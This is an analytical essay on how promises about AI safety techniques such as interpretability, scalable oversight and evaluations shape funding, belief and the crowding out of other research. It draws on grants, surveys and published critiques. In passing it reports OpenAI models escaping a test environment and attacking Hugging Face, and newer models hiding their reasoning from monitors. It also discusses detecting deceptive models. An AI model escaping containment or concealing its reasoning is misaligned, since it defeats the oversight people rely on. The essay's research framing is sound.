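Coefficient Giving has long been the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In February 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy, it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them over five months. The areas included several kinds of interpretability and tests for hidden misbehaviour. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, gives a figure of $336 million, but that comes from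 a 2023 overview and covers what the foundation had given by then. The foundation explains its AI grants mainly by the danger of a catastrophe from advanced AI. A funder with that motive needn't be confident in any one technique, so spreading the money over 21 areas makes sense.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, works on a larger scale. In March 2026 it said it would give away $1 billion that year across all its causes, compared with $7.6 million in 2024, as part of a $25 billion commitment, according to Almeida (2026), in *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants*. For AI model safety, it plans to fund independent testing and evaluations, stronger industry standards and basic research. It wants AI to be "safer by default" and hopes the research will help people avoid safety problems or "detect and address them early". This is a mild version of the promise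 of evaluations, in which tests find problems in time to fix them but do not establish that a system is safe.

OpenAI's early staff thought that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, according to the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI*, which now calls solving alignment "only one part of the puzzle". The other parts include independent research, public infrastructure and coordination within the industry. Superalignment's leaders never said that technical work would be enough, and their 2023 announcement also mentioned the need for new institutions. But they put the promise of a technical solution first, while the foundation uses the limits of such a solution as a reason to fund other things.

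The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example of a public fund for alignment. It started in July 2025 with £15 million, and government and private contributions had raised this to £27 million by February 2026. Individual grants can reach £1 million, according to Gend's *OpenAI Funds Research*. In the passage that Müller and Spielkamp quote, the institute justifies the fund by saying that current methods of training and controlling AI are "likely insufficient for the systems of tomorrow". It implies that research can help to fill this gap, but doesn't say which technique will do so.

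OpenAI gave $7.5 million of that money, for reasons quite unlike those it had offered in 2023, when it presented Superalignment as a focused effort led by one team. It now said that alignment research needed to "keep pace and scale diversity" and that no single organisation could make advanced AI safe (Business Today, 2026). In its own announcement, OpenAI argued for a "robust, diverse, independent ecosystem" of researchers with complementary approaches, though the sum it gave was fairly small.

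Another British body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), made a bolder promise with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. The programme's founders proposed combining mathematical models of the world with proofs about what an AI system would do in it. An AI "gatekeeper" would use these to check other systems, and developers could then offer numerical safety guarantees like those people expect from nuclear power stations and airliners. This approach is closer to formal verification than to any of the three families of techniques discussed here. The comparison with aircraft appeals for the same reason as Amodei's comparison with MRI scanners.

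The largest investments in interpretability have come from private investors. Goodfire raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second round was about four times the size of the Alignment Project. Anthropic took part in the first, and Amodei explained that it considered mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for turning opaque networks into systems that people can understand and steer, which is close to the promise in his essay. But investors also expect a return, and Goodfire presents interpretability as a way to build better commercial models and make scientific discoveries. Someone could invest for those reasons without having a view on whether the technique will catch deceptive AI.

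### Did the promises cause the funding?

Müller and Spielkamp argue that stories about the inevitable arrival of superintelligence make it look like the most urgent question of all, and that this partly explains where funders put their money. As evidence, they cite OpenAI's 2023 grants, Open Philanthropy's spending and the Alignment Project. These examples show that funders who worry about future AI spend money on it, but not what they would have done without the stories. The stories are also mostly about the danger of superintelligence, not the merits of a particular safety technique.

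Funders may support a safety technique for at least three reasons. They may believe a promise that it will work. They may be acting on experimental results, in which case the promise only describes what they already believed because of those results. Or they may be afraid of the risk and pay for whatever looks useful. These explanations overlap a good deal. OpenAI cited preliminary experiments as a reason for optimism about Superalignment, so a recruit who believed the promise may have been responding indirectly to results. And the more people fear superintelligence, the more attractive a promised method of controlling it becomes.

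Goodfire announced its first $50 million about a week before Amodei published his essay, so the essay did not bring in that round, although the investors may have heard similar promises earlier. The February 2026 round came after the essay, but also after more research and commercial work, so its timing fits all of the explanations.

Comparing techniques would be more informative, because fear of advanced AI gives funders a reason to spend more on safety as a whole but not to choose between interpretability, debate between models and formal proof. If two techniques had produced equally good results but their promoters had made very different promises, a difference in funding would suggest that the promises mattered. If funding for a technique rose only after successful experiments and fell after failures, results would be the better explanation. To check this, researchers would need an agreed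 measure of how good the results were and several years of funding figures for each technique, since combined totals such as the OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion can't be used for this comparison.

Internal memos, reviewers' comments and rejected applications could also show whether reviewers relied on the promised benefit. Public announcements are weaker evidence because they give reasons that suit the public, which the writer may have chosen after the decision. Rejected applications are especially valuable because they may contain the same promises as successful ones, which a study of successful applications alone would miss. Researchers could also send grant reviewers two versions of the same proposal, one promising a reliable lie detector in five years and the other presenting the method as worth exploring, and compare the scores. This would isolate the effect of the wording, though reviewers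 who know they aren't spending real money might score differently from those who are.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that promises about safety don't reliably bring in computing power. In 2023 it made a prominent promise, backed by a specific pledge of computing power that, according to Kahn's sources, it didn't fulfill. In 2026 it agreed to use a lot of computing power for monitoring after its models had escaped a test environment and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and after an unreleased model had reached the "critical" level in its safety framework. Danger, and a company rule that set consequences for it, seem to have led OpenAI to commit more computing power than the promise had. But the comparison is weak because it rests on one company's decisions three years apart, and by 2026 OpenAI also had far more computing power and better monitoring tools.

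The case that promises bring in people is stronger. Sutskever and Leike told machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch", and the grants that followed were open to newcomers. Anyone who changed fields to take one of those fellowships did so through a programme that the promise had helped create. We don't know how many of them would have come anyway, but interviews with the recipients and with applicants OpenAI turned down could provide at least a rough answer.

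### Can a field start without promises?

People who make promises have a serious defence, which is that somebody has to say what a new technique might achieve before there is proof. The technique has few results because nobody has paid for the work, and cautious funders won't pay until they see results. Individual researchers face a similar difficulty, because joining a field makes more sense if other researchers, employers and funders will join it too. Joly and Le Renard list this coordination among the main functions of promises, along with making a technology appear necessary and opening a path for its development. If enough people act on a promise, they can help make it true by giving the field the staff, equipment and training it needs to succeed.

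Such a promise can bring in resources and coordinate people's work, but it can't remove physical or technical limits. The coordination behind Moore's law worked only because physics left room for smaller transistors. Money and talent may likewise produce better interpretability tools, but they won't help if advanced models can hide their reasoning from every such tool. Superalignment also shows that a promise can fail to bring in even the resources that people control.

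The defence is right that almost any funder needs some reason to think a line of work could succeed, but a field can attract money without setting a deadline or claiming to solve the whole problem. The Alignment Project attracted millions of pounds by describing a gap in current methods and inviting many approaches to it. However, it started two years after Superalignment, when alignment was better known and had more researchers. Earlier, bolder promises may have helped create the audience for its more modest appeal.

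A bold promise may also be easier to hold a company to than a modest one. Sutskever and Leike gave a date, a standard of success and a quantity of computing power, however badly defined, and these details allowed Leike's colleagues and a journalist to say that OpenAI had not kept its word. A promise only to support a diverse ecosystem is easier to keep, and outsiders will find it harder to notice if the company breaks it.

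## Who believes the promises and who doubts them

The people who fund a safety technique or write it into a rule have seldom built it themselves. MacKenzie (1998), in *The Certainty Trough*, calls it an oversimplification to expect the builders to trust a technology most because they know it best. MacKenzie's diagram plots people's uncertainty about a technology against their distance from the work. Uncertainty is high among those who produce the knowledge, because they have seen experiments fail and know how much judgement lies behind a result. It is lower among those who use the results without having seen any of this, and this dip is the certainty trough. Uncertainty rises again among outsiders, who may have moral, economic or political objections or prefer a competing technology.

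### Hopes for animal organs

Brown and Michael used the trough to interpret their interviews about transplanting animal organs into people. In the early 1990s, one of the main British companies in the field expected to run clinical trials in 1996. Genetic engineers had found a way to make animal tissue look more human to the immune system, and many people assumed the rest would be easy once immediate rejection had been prevented. Other immune reactions then caused difficulties. A decade later the interviewees agreed that hopes had been too high. One researcher recalled heart surgeons talking as if everyone would get a pig heart at fifty. A regulator said that whole organs had seemed "just round the corner", so the official committee included a transplant surgeon but no neurologists, although animal cells might also have helped treat the brain.

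The cautious researchers, confident surgeons and confident regulator fit the trough well. But their accounts are memories, and the researcher who had "never really quite understood" the optimism said so after it had collapsed. Brown and Michael themselves warn that people tend to remember their old expectations in a way that matches what happened.

Some scientists had also made very confident claims, which seems to contradict the model. Brown and Michael answer that such a scientist has two roles. As a researcher she knows the difficulties, but as an entrepreneur she uses her findings to attract investment and speaks with a user's confidence, and she need not feel any contradiction. This is plausible, but it makes the model hard to refute, because anyone can explain away a confident researcher by calling her a user. A fair test has to assign people to groups before looking at what they believe.

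The interviewees disagreed about whether stem cells, the next great hope, would disappoint as animal organ transplants had. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of animal organs admitted that he and many colleagues had not foreseen how long the work would take, but he expected fewer obstacles with stem cells because putting a pig kidney into a person was "an unnatural thing to do". A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, where much of the interest in cloning began, thought stem cells would hit the "same brick walls", and blamed the pressure to exaggerate when raising money. From a small number of interviews, Brown and Michael conclude that people close to primary research in biotechnology saw the disappointment as a general pattern, while people further away saw it as one technology's failure. The surgeon's case also suggests that working closely on one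 technique doesn't make a person cautious about another.

### Applying the trough to AI safety

If the model holds for AI safety, the researchers who build interpretability tools or run evaluations, as well as outside opponents, would doubt these techniques more than the executives, funders and officials who rely on them do. People who admit that one technique has disappointed them could still believe in the next, especially if they don't work on it.

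It is often hard to say who counts as a user. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Lahsen describes this difficulty among climate modellers, who build their models at many sites and also use them. Lahsen found that modellers were sometimes worse than some users at spotting a model's flaws, so people who work closely with a technology are not always more cautious about it. Anthropic's staff similarly both develop interpretability tools and use them to audit models. Scalable oversight, by contrast, may have almost no users yet. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using the field's oversight protocols in production, though simpler forms of AI feedback are common in training.

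### What safety researchers say

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer from the research organisation FAR AI spoke to 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction would reduce existential risk the most, the experts most often chose mechanistic interpretability, with six in favour and two against. Governance research and tests of a model's outward behaviour came next, with four each.

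Neel Nanda, who worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and whose team later changed direction, put the technique in "the 'big if true' category". Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher concerned with detecting deception, was more definite. He found it hard to imagine succeeding without interpretability "unless we just get lucky". These two views seem to fit the certainty trough, since the person building the tool was more guarded than the person who needed it. But Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for the funder Open Philanthropy, was the most doubtful of the three. She thought behavioural tests might supply up to 85 per cent of what was needed, while researchers had "no traction" on interpretability and perhaps no time for the breakthroughs it required.

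In spring 2024, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, most of them recruited through the online forum LessWrong (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). The respondents rated evaluations and interpretability as the most promising research directions. But they generally disagreed that the field was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and about two-thirds supported pausing or slowing AI development. They could therefore rate one technique above others without expecting it to work in time.

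They were less enthusiastic about having AI do the alignment research, which was OpenAI's plan for Superalignment. They may have been cautious because they know the work, or they may have seen the plan as a rival to their own research, since most of them presumably worked on something else.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) measured such preferences. They listed 105 areas of technical research and invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of important papers in those areas. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 replied. Respondents used five-point scales to rate whether solving the main problems in each area they knew would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether spending $10 million on it over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying an area's two average ratings gave its "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

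Evaluations of dangerous capabilities took six of the top ten places. Tests of whether AI can help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second with a score of 20.22, although only three people rated them. Validating and applying interpretability methods came 13th with 17.5. Iterated distillation and amplification, a form of scalable oversight that uses AI-assisted people to train successively stronger models, scored 4.00 for importance but only 3.22 for tractability.

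These scores don't measure whether respondents expected a technique to work. Respondents rated importance on the assumption that researchers had already solved the problem, and $10 million could buy measurable progress on a technique that never becomes reliable. An older survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023), has the same limitation. In it, 98 per cent of 51 experts agreed that AI companies should run dangerous-capability evaluations, but someone can want a test run without trusting a model that passes it.

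O'Brien and colleagues also used their results to appeal to funders. They called evaluation research "undercapitalized" and described it as a strong signal that 52 of the 53 respondents had found at least one area both important and tractable. The replies were anonymous, so nobody could check whether respondents had favoured their own fields. Researchers who tell funders which research deserves money at least partly play the role that Brown and Michael assign to the entrepreneur.

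In the summer of 2026 the research group Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML) asked people how far they agreed that, over roughly the next two years, deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from mechanistic interpretability tools. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking?* reports that 84 per cent of those who voted on a public forum agreed. A panel of 14 invited researchers was split, with an average agreement of 0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought models would be able to hide such behaviour only if developers trained them hard against the tools or let them shape their successors' training, which is close to the condition in Amodei's footnote.

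The panel appeared to have more faith in interpretability than the wider community did. This is the reverse of what the trough predicts if the voters are users, but it fits if they are outsiders. The panel is also a poor sample of people who build the tools. It included a researcher from Goodfire, but one reader counted about five members who mainly study animal welfare or digital minds. Another reader, commenting on CaML's *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, said the questions were so loosely defined that they could answer anywhere from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

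Some researchers are hopeful about alignment as a whole. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, one of FAR AI's interviewees, who now finds the problem much easier than expected because developers can fail many times and learn from their mistakes. His reasons include the cost of new models and the smoothness of progress, so his optimism doesn't depend on any one technique.

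### Executives, funders and officials

The clearest contrast of the kind MacKenzie would expect is at Anthropic. Amodei bet on diagnosing very advanced models, a much bolder goal than the interpretability team's own, which Lindsey describes as having some effect on safety work. But Lindsey was writing about a year later, and Amodei may have lowered his expectations by then.

Funders and officials often sound less confident than the model suggests. In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked 59 attendees to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. According to *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. This is weak evidence of doubt, because someone who thinks technical research is promising but already well funded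 would answer the same way. The attendees who wrote memos expressed doubt more directly. They broadly agreed that current evaluation practices were "necessary but insufficient", and disagreed about whether automated alignment research was a real strategy or just a hope. Critics of the survey objected that the organisers had invited people who already shared a particular outlook.

David Krueger, another of FAR AI's interviewees, described officials much as MacKenzie would, saying that people outside the field, including policymakers, fill gaps in their knowledge with "wildly optimistic assumptions". But he was talking about how serious they think the danger is, and someone who underestimates the danger may never have thought about safety techniques.

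Some officials doubt the techniques. The UK AI Security Institute based the case for its alignment fund on such doubt, and its staff may have learned this caution first-hand, since the institute also tests models. The national-security respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* had little confidence in current or proposed measures to constrain AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that experts expected practical safeguards to make harms less severe, but still put the chance of catastrophe from several risks above 10 per cent. Both results concern protective measures in general rather than safety techniques specifically. Laws don't reliably show officials' confidence either, because a legislator may require a test only because nothing better is available.

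### What the doubters expect

Critics of AI safety also have expectations that can influence funding and regulation. In March 2024 the linguist Emily Bender, in *"AI safety" is AI hype*, attacked a report commissioned by the US government that proposed requiring companies to get permission to train the largest models and spending federal money on alignment research. Bender called alignment a "fool's errand" and the feared dangers imaginary. She wanted policymakers to address harms that AI was already causing, such as the theft of creative work and the exploitation of workers who clean up models' output. A legislator who agreed with her would have had a reason to cut the alignment funding and write different rules.

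Salvaggio (2025) is more sympathetic in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*. He regards most people who worry about AI risk as sincere, and says that belief can change the world as much as reality does. He fears that talk of superhuman AI leads people to trust brittle systems with work they can't do. His argument depends on his expectation that AI is nowhere near outsmarting humanity, and progress since October 2025 has badly weakened it. Bender's dismissal of loss of control is also harder to defend after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Even if both critics are wrong about the danger, they could still be right to doubt that interpretability or scalable oversight will contain it.

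Some insiders have doubts like these too. One respondent to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, wrote that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

Other doubters think the danger is real and the techniques will come too late. Transformer reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, fears researchers will not have enough time to learn from their failures before AGI arrives. Ben Cottier told FAR AI's interviewer that he wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies and that researchers would need to try many, so buying time was a useful goal. Anyone who accepts this forecast has a reason to support a pause, which Bender's readers would probably consider a distraction.

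Pessimism can also be part of an appeal for resources. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that research is not on track, but that the problem is solvable with an effort that matches its seriousness. The gloomy view of current work makes the promise of a solution more urgent, as in OpenAI's announcement of Superalignment. Brown and Michael similarly argue that the Roslin researcher's warning about stem cells was more than a detached observation, because it made it harder for promoters of stem cells to win allies.

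### Trough or self-interest?

Self-interest explains much of this, even without MacKenzie's argument. An executive whose company leads in interpretability gains when others believe in it. The AI specialists Galanos interviewed had an interest both in exaggerating and in complaining about hype. Brown and Michael add that people who raise expectations often escape the consequences of disappointing them. Biotechnology entrepreneurs, for example, could profit from a rising share price and move on to the next technology, leaving investors, patients and public bodies with the losses. Critics have interests too. Bender's newsletter, for example, advertises the book *The AI Con*.

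Self-interest explains less well why some researchers are cautious about techniques their careers depend on. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers whether people could detect deception and dangerous capabilities just as well without interpretability. A cynic could reply that caution protects a researcher's reputation. The review also gives a reason to pay for more research, since it names better evaluation methods and safety benchmarks as the field's most pressing open problems.

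The kidney patients in Brown and Michael's study are harder for the cynic to explain. According to the regulator, patients' associations pushed hard for animal organs until they learned about the obstacles, and then their expectations fell rapidly. Patients needed organs as much as before, so the most likely cause is what they had learned, although some had by then moved their hopes to stem cells. The trough adds an explanation of how people's confidence can change while their interests stay the same.

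The AI surveys can't show whether the same thing happens with safety techniques, because researchers, executives, funders and officials never all answered the same question, and no survey followed people as they learned more. Someone could run a small study of this by asking officials how likely a particular interpretability tool is to find a fault planted in a model, then asking them again after they had spent a month with the team that builds the tool.

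## When support for one technique displaces other work

Crowding out occurs when support for one technique takes money, people or attention away from other approaches. Someone can think interpretability is worth studying and still object to how many people study it for this reason. To show that crowding out has happened, a critic has to compare what the other approaches have with what they would have had if the favoured technique had attracted less support.

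A technique's popularity alone doesn't show that it has displaced other work. Suppose a field has 20 projects on interpretability and 10 on AI control, which tries to limit the harm an untrustworthy model can do. A few years later, it has 90 on interpretability and 30 on control. Control's share has fallen from a third to a quarter, but its number of projects has tripled. Control might have grown to 50 projects without interpretability's success, but we can't tell that from the shares.

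Crowding out isn't always a mistake. A funder who moves money from a weak method to a strong one crowds out the weak one, and is probably right to do so. Crowding out is also easier to reverse than lock-in, the process Joly describes in which a favoured technology improves through use until its neglected rivals can't catch up. Crowding out can end as soon as the money comes back.

### What a critic has to show

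The complaint that a promise about one technique harmed other safety work combines four claims:

1. Researchers, money or attention are limited.
2. The promise moved some of them to the technique.
3. They would otherwise have gone to other safety work.
4. That work was at least as valuable.

A person can accept that support for one technique crowded out other work without accepting that this did any harm. If the displaced work was exactly as valuable as the work that replaced it, the only loss was the effort of changing direction. Critics therefore usually need to show that the displaced work was more valuable.

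Funding and supervision are most clearly limited in the short run. A foundation fixes its budget for the year, and an experienced researcher can supervise only a few newcomers. Over several years, both can grow. Wiblin, introducing an interview with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says mechanistic interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, amid "enormous hype". Some of those people probably came from outside safety research, in which case the number of safety researchers wasn't fixed.

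Showing that a promise influenced anyone is harder, because interpretability has other attractions. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) points out that academics can study it without the largest models and can readily publish what they find. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) suggests that mathematically minded people like the idea of a complete, nuts-and-bolts understanding. A graduate student might choose the field for either reason without having heard what Amodei expects of it.

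Timing can help separate these causes, but only over a long period. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which documents 323 events in 18 research directions between 2005 and June 2026, reports that money and research attention rarely coincide and that one tends to follow the other by years. A rise in funding just after a promise may therefore have an earlier cause, and a promise that seems to have had no effect may have one years later.

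Nobody can directly observe what people would have done otherwise, but career records help a little. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* describes a dataset of more than 600 people who completed safety fellowships, and lists as an open question how many still work in the field one, two or three years later. Better evidence might come from applicants who narrowly missed a place on an interpretability project. If most of them went into other safety work, those who got a place would probably have done the same. If most went back to physics or took software jobs, the project displaced very little other safety work.

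The value of supporting an alternative depends on what one more person or grant would add to it. Even if interpretability were the most important technique in the field, a researcher might discover less as the five-hundredth person working on it than as the tenth person working on a neglected problem. Few surveys measure this difference. O'Brien and colleagues came close by asking what $10 million would achieve in each area, but their respondents rated the effect of a fixed sum rather than of one more researcher.

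### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a promise draws 100 researchers to a technique, 60 of them new to AI safety and 40 from other safety work. Some years later, 15 of the newcomers move to other safety work. That work has then lost 40 people and gained 15, a net loss of 25 people.

That assumes that, without the promise, the 40 would have stayed where they were and none of the 60 would have entered safety research. The table shows how the result changes with different assumptions or numbers.

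| Assumption | People lost to other safety work | People gained later | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40 | 15 | −25 |
| 10 of the newcomers would have joined other safety work anyway | 50 | 15 | −35 |
| 26 of the 40 would have left safety research anyway | 14 | 15 | +1 |
| 45 newcomers later move to other safety work, instead of 15 | 40 | 45 | +5 |
| Only 12 of the 100 come from other safety work, and a quarter of the 88 newcomers later move there | 12 | 22 | +10 |

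If a quarter of the newcomers move on to other safety work, as in the original example, that work has a net gain in people when fewer than 20 of the 100 came from it. If 40 came from it, more than 40 of the 60 newcomers would have to move on to it for a net gain.

Safety research as a whole can benefit even when other approaches lose people. In the original example, the technique ends up with 85 more people and other safety work with 25 fewer, so the field has 60 more researchers. Suppose each person in other safety work contributes one unit of value. The promise would leave safety research worse off only if each person added to the technique contributed less than about 0.3 units (25 divided by 85). If all 100 had come from other safety work and stayed with the technique, each would have to contribute at least one unit to make up for the work they left.

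Headcounts leave out some drawbacks. The 40 leave at once, while the 15 arrive years later, perhaps too late for urgent work. The 60 newcomers also need salaries and computing power. If the same foundations pay for these, other projects can lose funding even if no researcher changes jobs. The newcomers also gave up work outside AI safety that may have had some value.

### Counting projects and papers

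In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* counted the research themes newcomers to the field can train in. It covered projects and mentors' research streams publicly listed by four fellowships (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp), where newcomers do research under a more senior person. Garg, who had been applying for such positions, tagged each entry by theme and treated it as the mentor's bet on what the next researchers should learn.

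Counting projects by subject is a good way to find out which subjects mentors favour. It is a weaker measure of how people and money are distributed, since one project may take five fellows and another only one. A count from one season also can't show whether any subject lost projects, because there is no earlier figure to compare it with.

Projects are also hard to count by subject because one project can fall under several. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one from the University of California, Berkeley, on detecting and halting an AI agent's harmful plans from its internal activity. SPAR tagged it as alignment, AI control and mechanistic interpretability. Counting it under all three would add to subjects that, according to the crowding-out argument, compete with each other. The project also uses representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons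 at once. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend this method as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability, so a project they would welcome could be counted as more of the work they want to cut.

Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each paper to one category. The largest category, with 39 per cent of the papers, was better use of human feedback, which included debate and other forms of scalable oversight. Mechanistic interpretability came second with 24 per cent, followed by robustness with 13 per cent and safety evaluations with 11 per cent. Only one paper used model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty in order to study the fault. None dealt mainly with AI control or with the risks of many AI systems interacting.

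Interpretability's share of companies' published papers may overstate its share of their work, because companies don't publish everything and Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability relatively safe to publish. A paper on defending a model against attack, by contrast, may help attackers.

In their review, Delaney and colleagues also attributed the gaps to companies' incentives, which favour safety research that improves their reputation, helps them comply with regulation or makes their products more useful. They therefore expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and "safety by design", which includes formal proofs about a system's behaviour, to progress slowly without outside money. If they were right, cutting interpretability research wouldn't by itself have filled these gaps, because companies could have spent the savings on something more profitable.

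A research gap can close while a popular technique stays popular. AI control had no papers in the sample, but less than two years later SPAR was using it as a project label. This is only suggestive, since SPAR's mentors and the three companies are different groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that interpretability crowded out all other work. Some approaches also help each other. For instance, the planted-fault exercise that Amodei cited as evidence for interpretability needed something very like a model organism.

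### The dispute over interpretability

Segerie (2023), in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, rejected most of the 20 ways Nanda had suggested interpretability might reduce risk. Segerie's main objection was that other methods could probably achieve the same goals better. The most common motive for the research was to catch deceptive models, but Segerie expected that a company that discovered deception in 2023 would do so mostly by ordinary prompting.

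Segerie named several neglected ways to study deception. Researchers could attack models with inputs designed to make them misbehave, build small models that deceive, or watch for conditions that deception probably requires, such as long-term goals and a model's awareness of its own situation. Segerie thought conceptual work on how deception might arise was more urgent than any interpretability research then under way.

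Delaney and colleagues' count partly supports this list. They found only one paper on model organisms in two and a half years, which looks like neglect, but they found ten on robustness, which covers much of the work on hostile inputs. Segerie admitted to overstating some claims to start a discussion, and still called interpretability research commendable, though no longer a priority.

Hendrycks and Hiscott went further in May 2025, a month after Amodei's essay, describing the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent" after more than a decade and millions of dollars. They doubted that anyone could explain a model that fills terabytes briefly enough for a person to grasp without leaving out the unusual cases where accidents are most likely. They concluded that funders should scale the work down and plan as if it will fail.

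They come closest to blaming promises directly. They argue that attention should depend on a technique's track record rather than mainly on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". But they don't name a project that lost money to interpretability, or estimate how much of the field's funding followed from what Anthropic's leaders said. They warn of overinvestment "potentially to the neglect of" better ideas, which is about as strong a claim as their evidence supports. They also have a stake in the comparison with representation engineering, which they have used in their own work to make models more honest and harder to attack.

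Defenders can reply that interpretability attracts people who would never have worked on debate or evaluations. Amodei appealed to neuroscientists, for example, most of whom would presumably have stayed in neuroscience otherwise. Segerie accepted a similar point, calling outreach the best argument for interpretability so far. This is plausible, but supporting it would require figures on where newcomers came from and where they went next, like those in the example.

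At least one team of interpretability researchers has taken up other work. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering to problems it considers critical to AGI going well, including many outside mechanistic interpretability. The team thinks this is the natural way for people with its training to be useful. These researchers resemble the 15 in the example who moved on, except that they moved as a team and kept the name of their old field.

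Another defence is that basic science pays off unpredictably. A sceptic in the dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, who thought the work was far from useful, conceded that it is hard to be confident a new field will fail, and that methods can become useful as they slowly grow more powerful. Delaney and colleagues likewise think funders should often back long shots whose success would matter a great deal. This is a fair answer to a demand for quick results, but it applies equally to formal proofs or multi-agent safety, so it is a reason to fund uncertain research in general rather than to put most of the funding into interpretability.

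The value of the alternatives can also change. Segerie's preference for prompting depended on testers being able to learn enough from what a model writes. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, testers who read only a model's words will catch less, and tools that inspect its activations will become more useful, provided they work. So even if moving from behavioural testing to interpretability was a bad choice for a researcher in 2023, it might be a good one by the standards of 2026.

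Delaney and colleagues argue for a mixed portfolio, in which governments and charities back different research than companies do. The argument is strongest for techniques that would fail for different reasons. Debate fails if a model can persuade its judge of something false, while interpretability fails if researchers misread the model's internal signals, so one could still work if the other didn't. The argument counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's proposal if funders would cut interpretability to almost nothing, but supports it if interpretability already takes so much money that other research goes unfunded, and it isn't enough to establish whether 24 per cent of the papers is too many.

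Interpretability researchers also argue about displacement among themselves. The Google DeepMind team wants more researchers to take its pragmatic approach, which measures progress by performance on test tasks. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that better scores could become the only progress anyone recognises. Methods that study a model's internals take extra resources, but they are judged against simpler methods that ignore the internals. If that happened, projects that taught people something about the model without beating the simpler methods would not survive. The post's example is a method that turns a model's activations into written explanations. Its developers acknowledged that the method is a black box too, and that nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given explanation.

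In *Returning to ARC*, a researcher rejoining the Alignment Research Center to look for mechanistic explanations of neural networks says the safety community undervalues this kind of work. Hendrycks and Hiscott think it gets too much support. The researcher and these critics may be talking about different work, since the center has its own research agenda and Hendrycks and Hiscott were criticising methods that larger teams had used. People on several sides of this dispute regard their own approach as the neglected one, so a researcher's complaint of neglect is weak evidence that other work has displaced theirs unless figures support it.

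### Laws, institutions and present harms

Technical safety research may also displace other kinds of work, such as reforming institutions, drafting laws or dealing with harms that AI already causes. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes a "distraction argument". People who make it say that a focus on unlikely catastrophes takes talent, funding and attention from harms that fall mostly on marginalised groups, and delays justice until the speculative risks have been dealt with. They object to AI safety as a whole, and would presumably object just as much if the money went to debate instead of interpretability.

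Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the AI safety and AI ethics research communities are. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, and used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. They sorted papers and authors by whether the keywords came from their safety list, their ethics list or both, and mapped co-authorship. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1 per cent of collaborations were between people in the same category. Five per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities.

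These figures describe who works together, and they could be the same whether or not safety research had taken people or funding from ethics research. If anything, the separation makes it less likely that many researchers moved from ethics to safety, because researchers in separate groups can't easily replace each other. Safety research could still have taken grants, or students who hadn't yet chosen a field. The separation is also less complete than the main figure suggests, since about half of the authors with two or more papers had used terms from both lists.

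Roytburg and Miller found 2,874 papers purely about safety and 2,959 purely about ethics, so the totals don't suggest that safety had pushed ethics out of these conferences either. But two of the 12 conferences specialise in ethics, which raises its total, and combining six years of papers could hide a recent decline. To test the distraction argument, someone would need to check funders' budgets over the same years to see whether grants for ethics fell, or grew more slowly, when grants for safety rose.

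Much ethics research is technical, so the comparison provides little evidence about work on laws and institutions. Competition for people is probably weaker there, because a lawyer who drafts liability rules was unlikely to become an interpretability researcher, or the reverse. But some generalists do have to choose. MATS's *Summer 2025* page lists Policy & Governance and Strategy & Forecasting as tracks beside its technical ones, and a promise that a technical problem is nearly solved could influence which track they pick.

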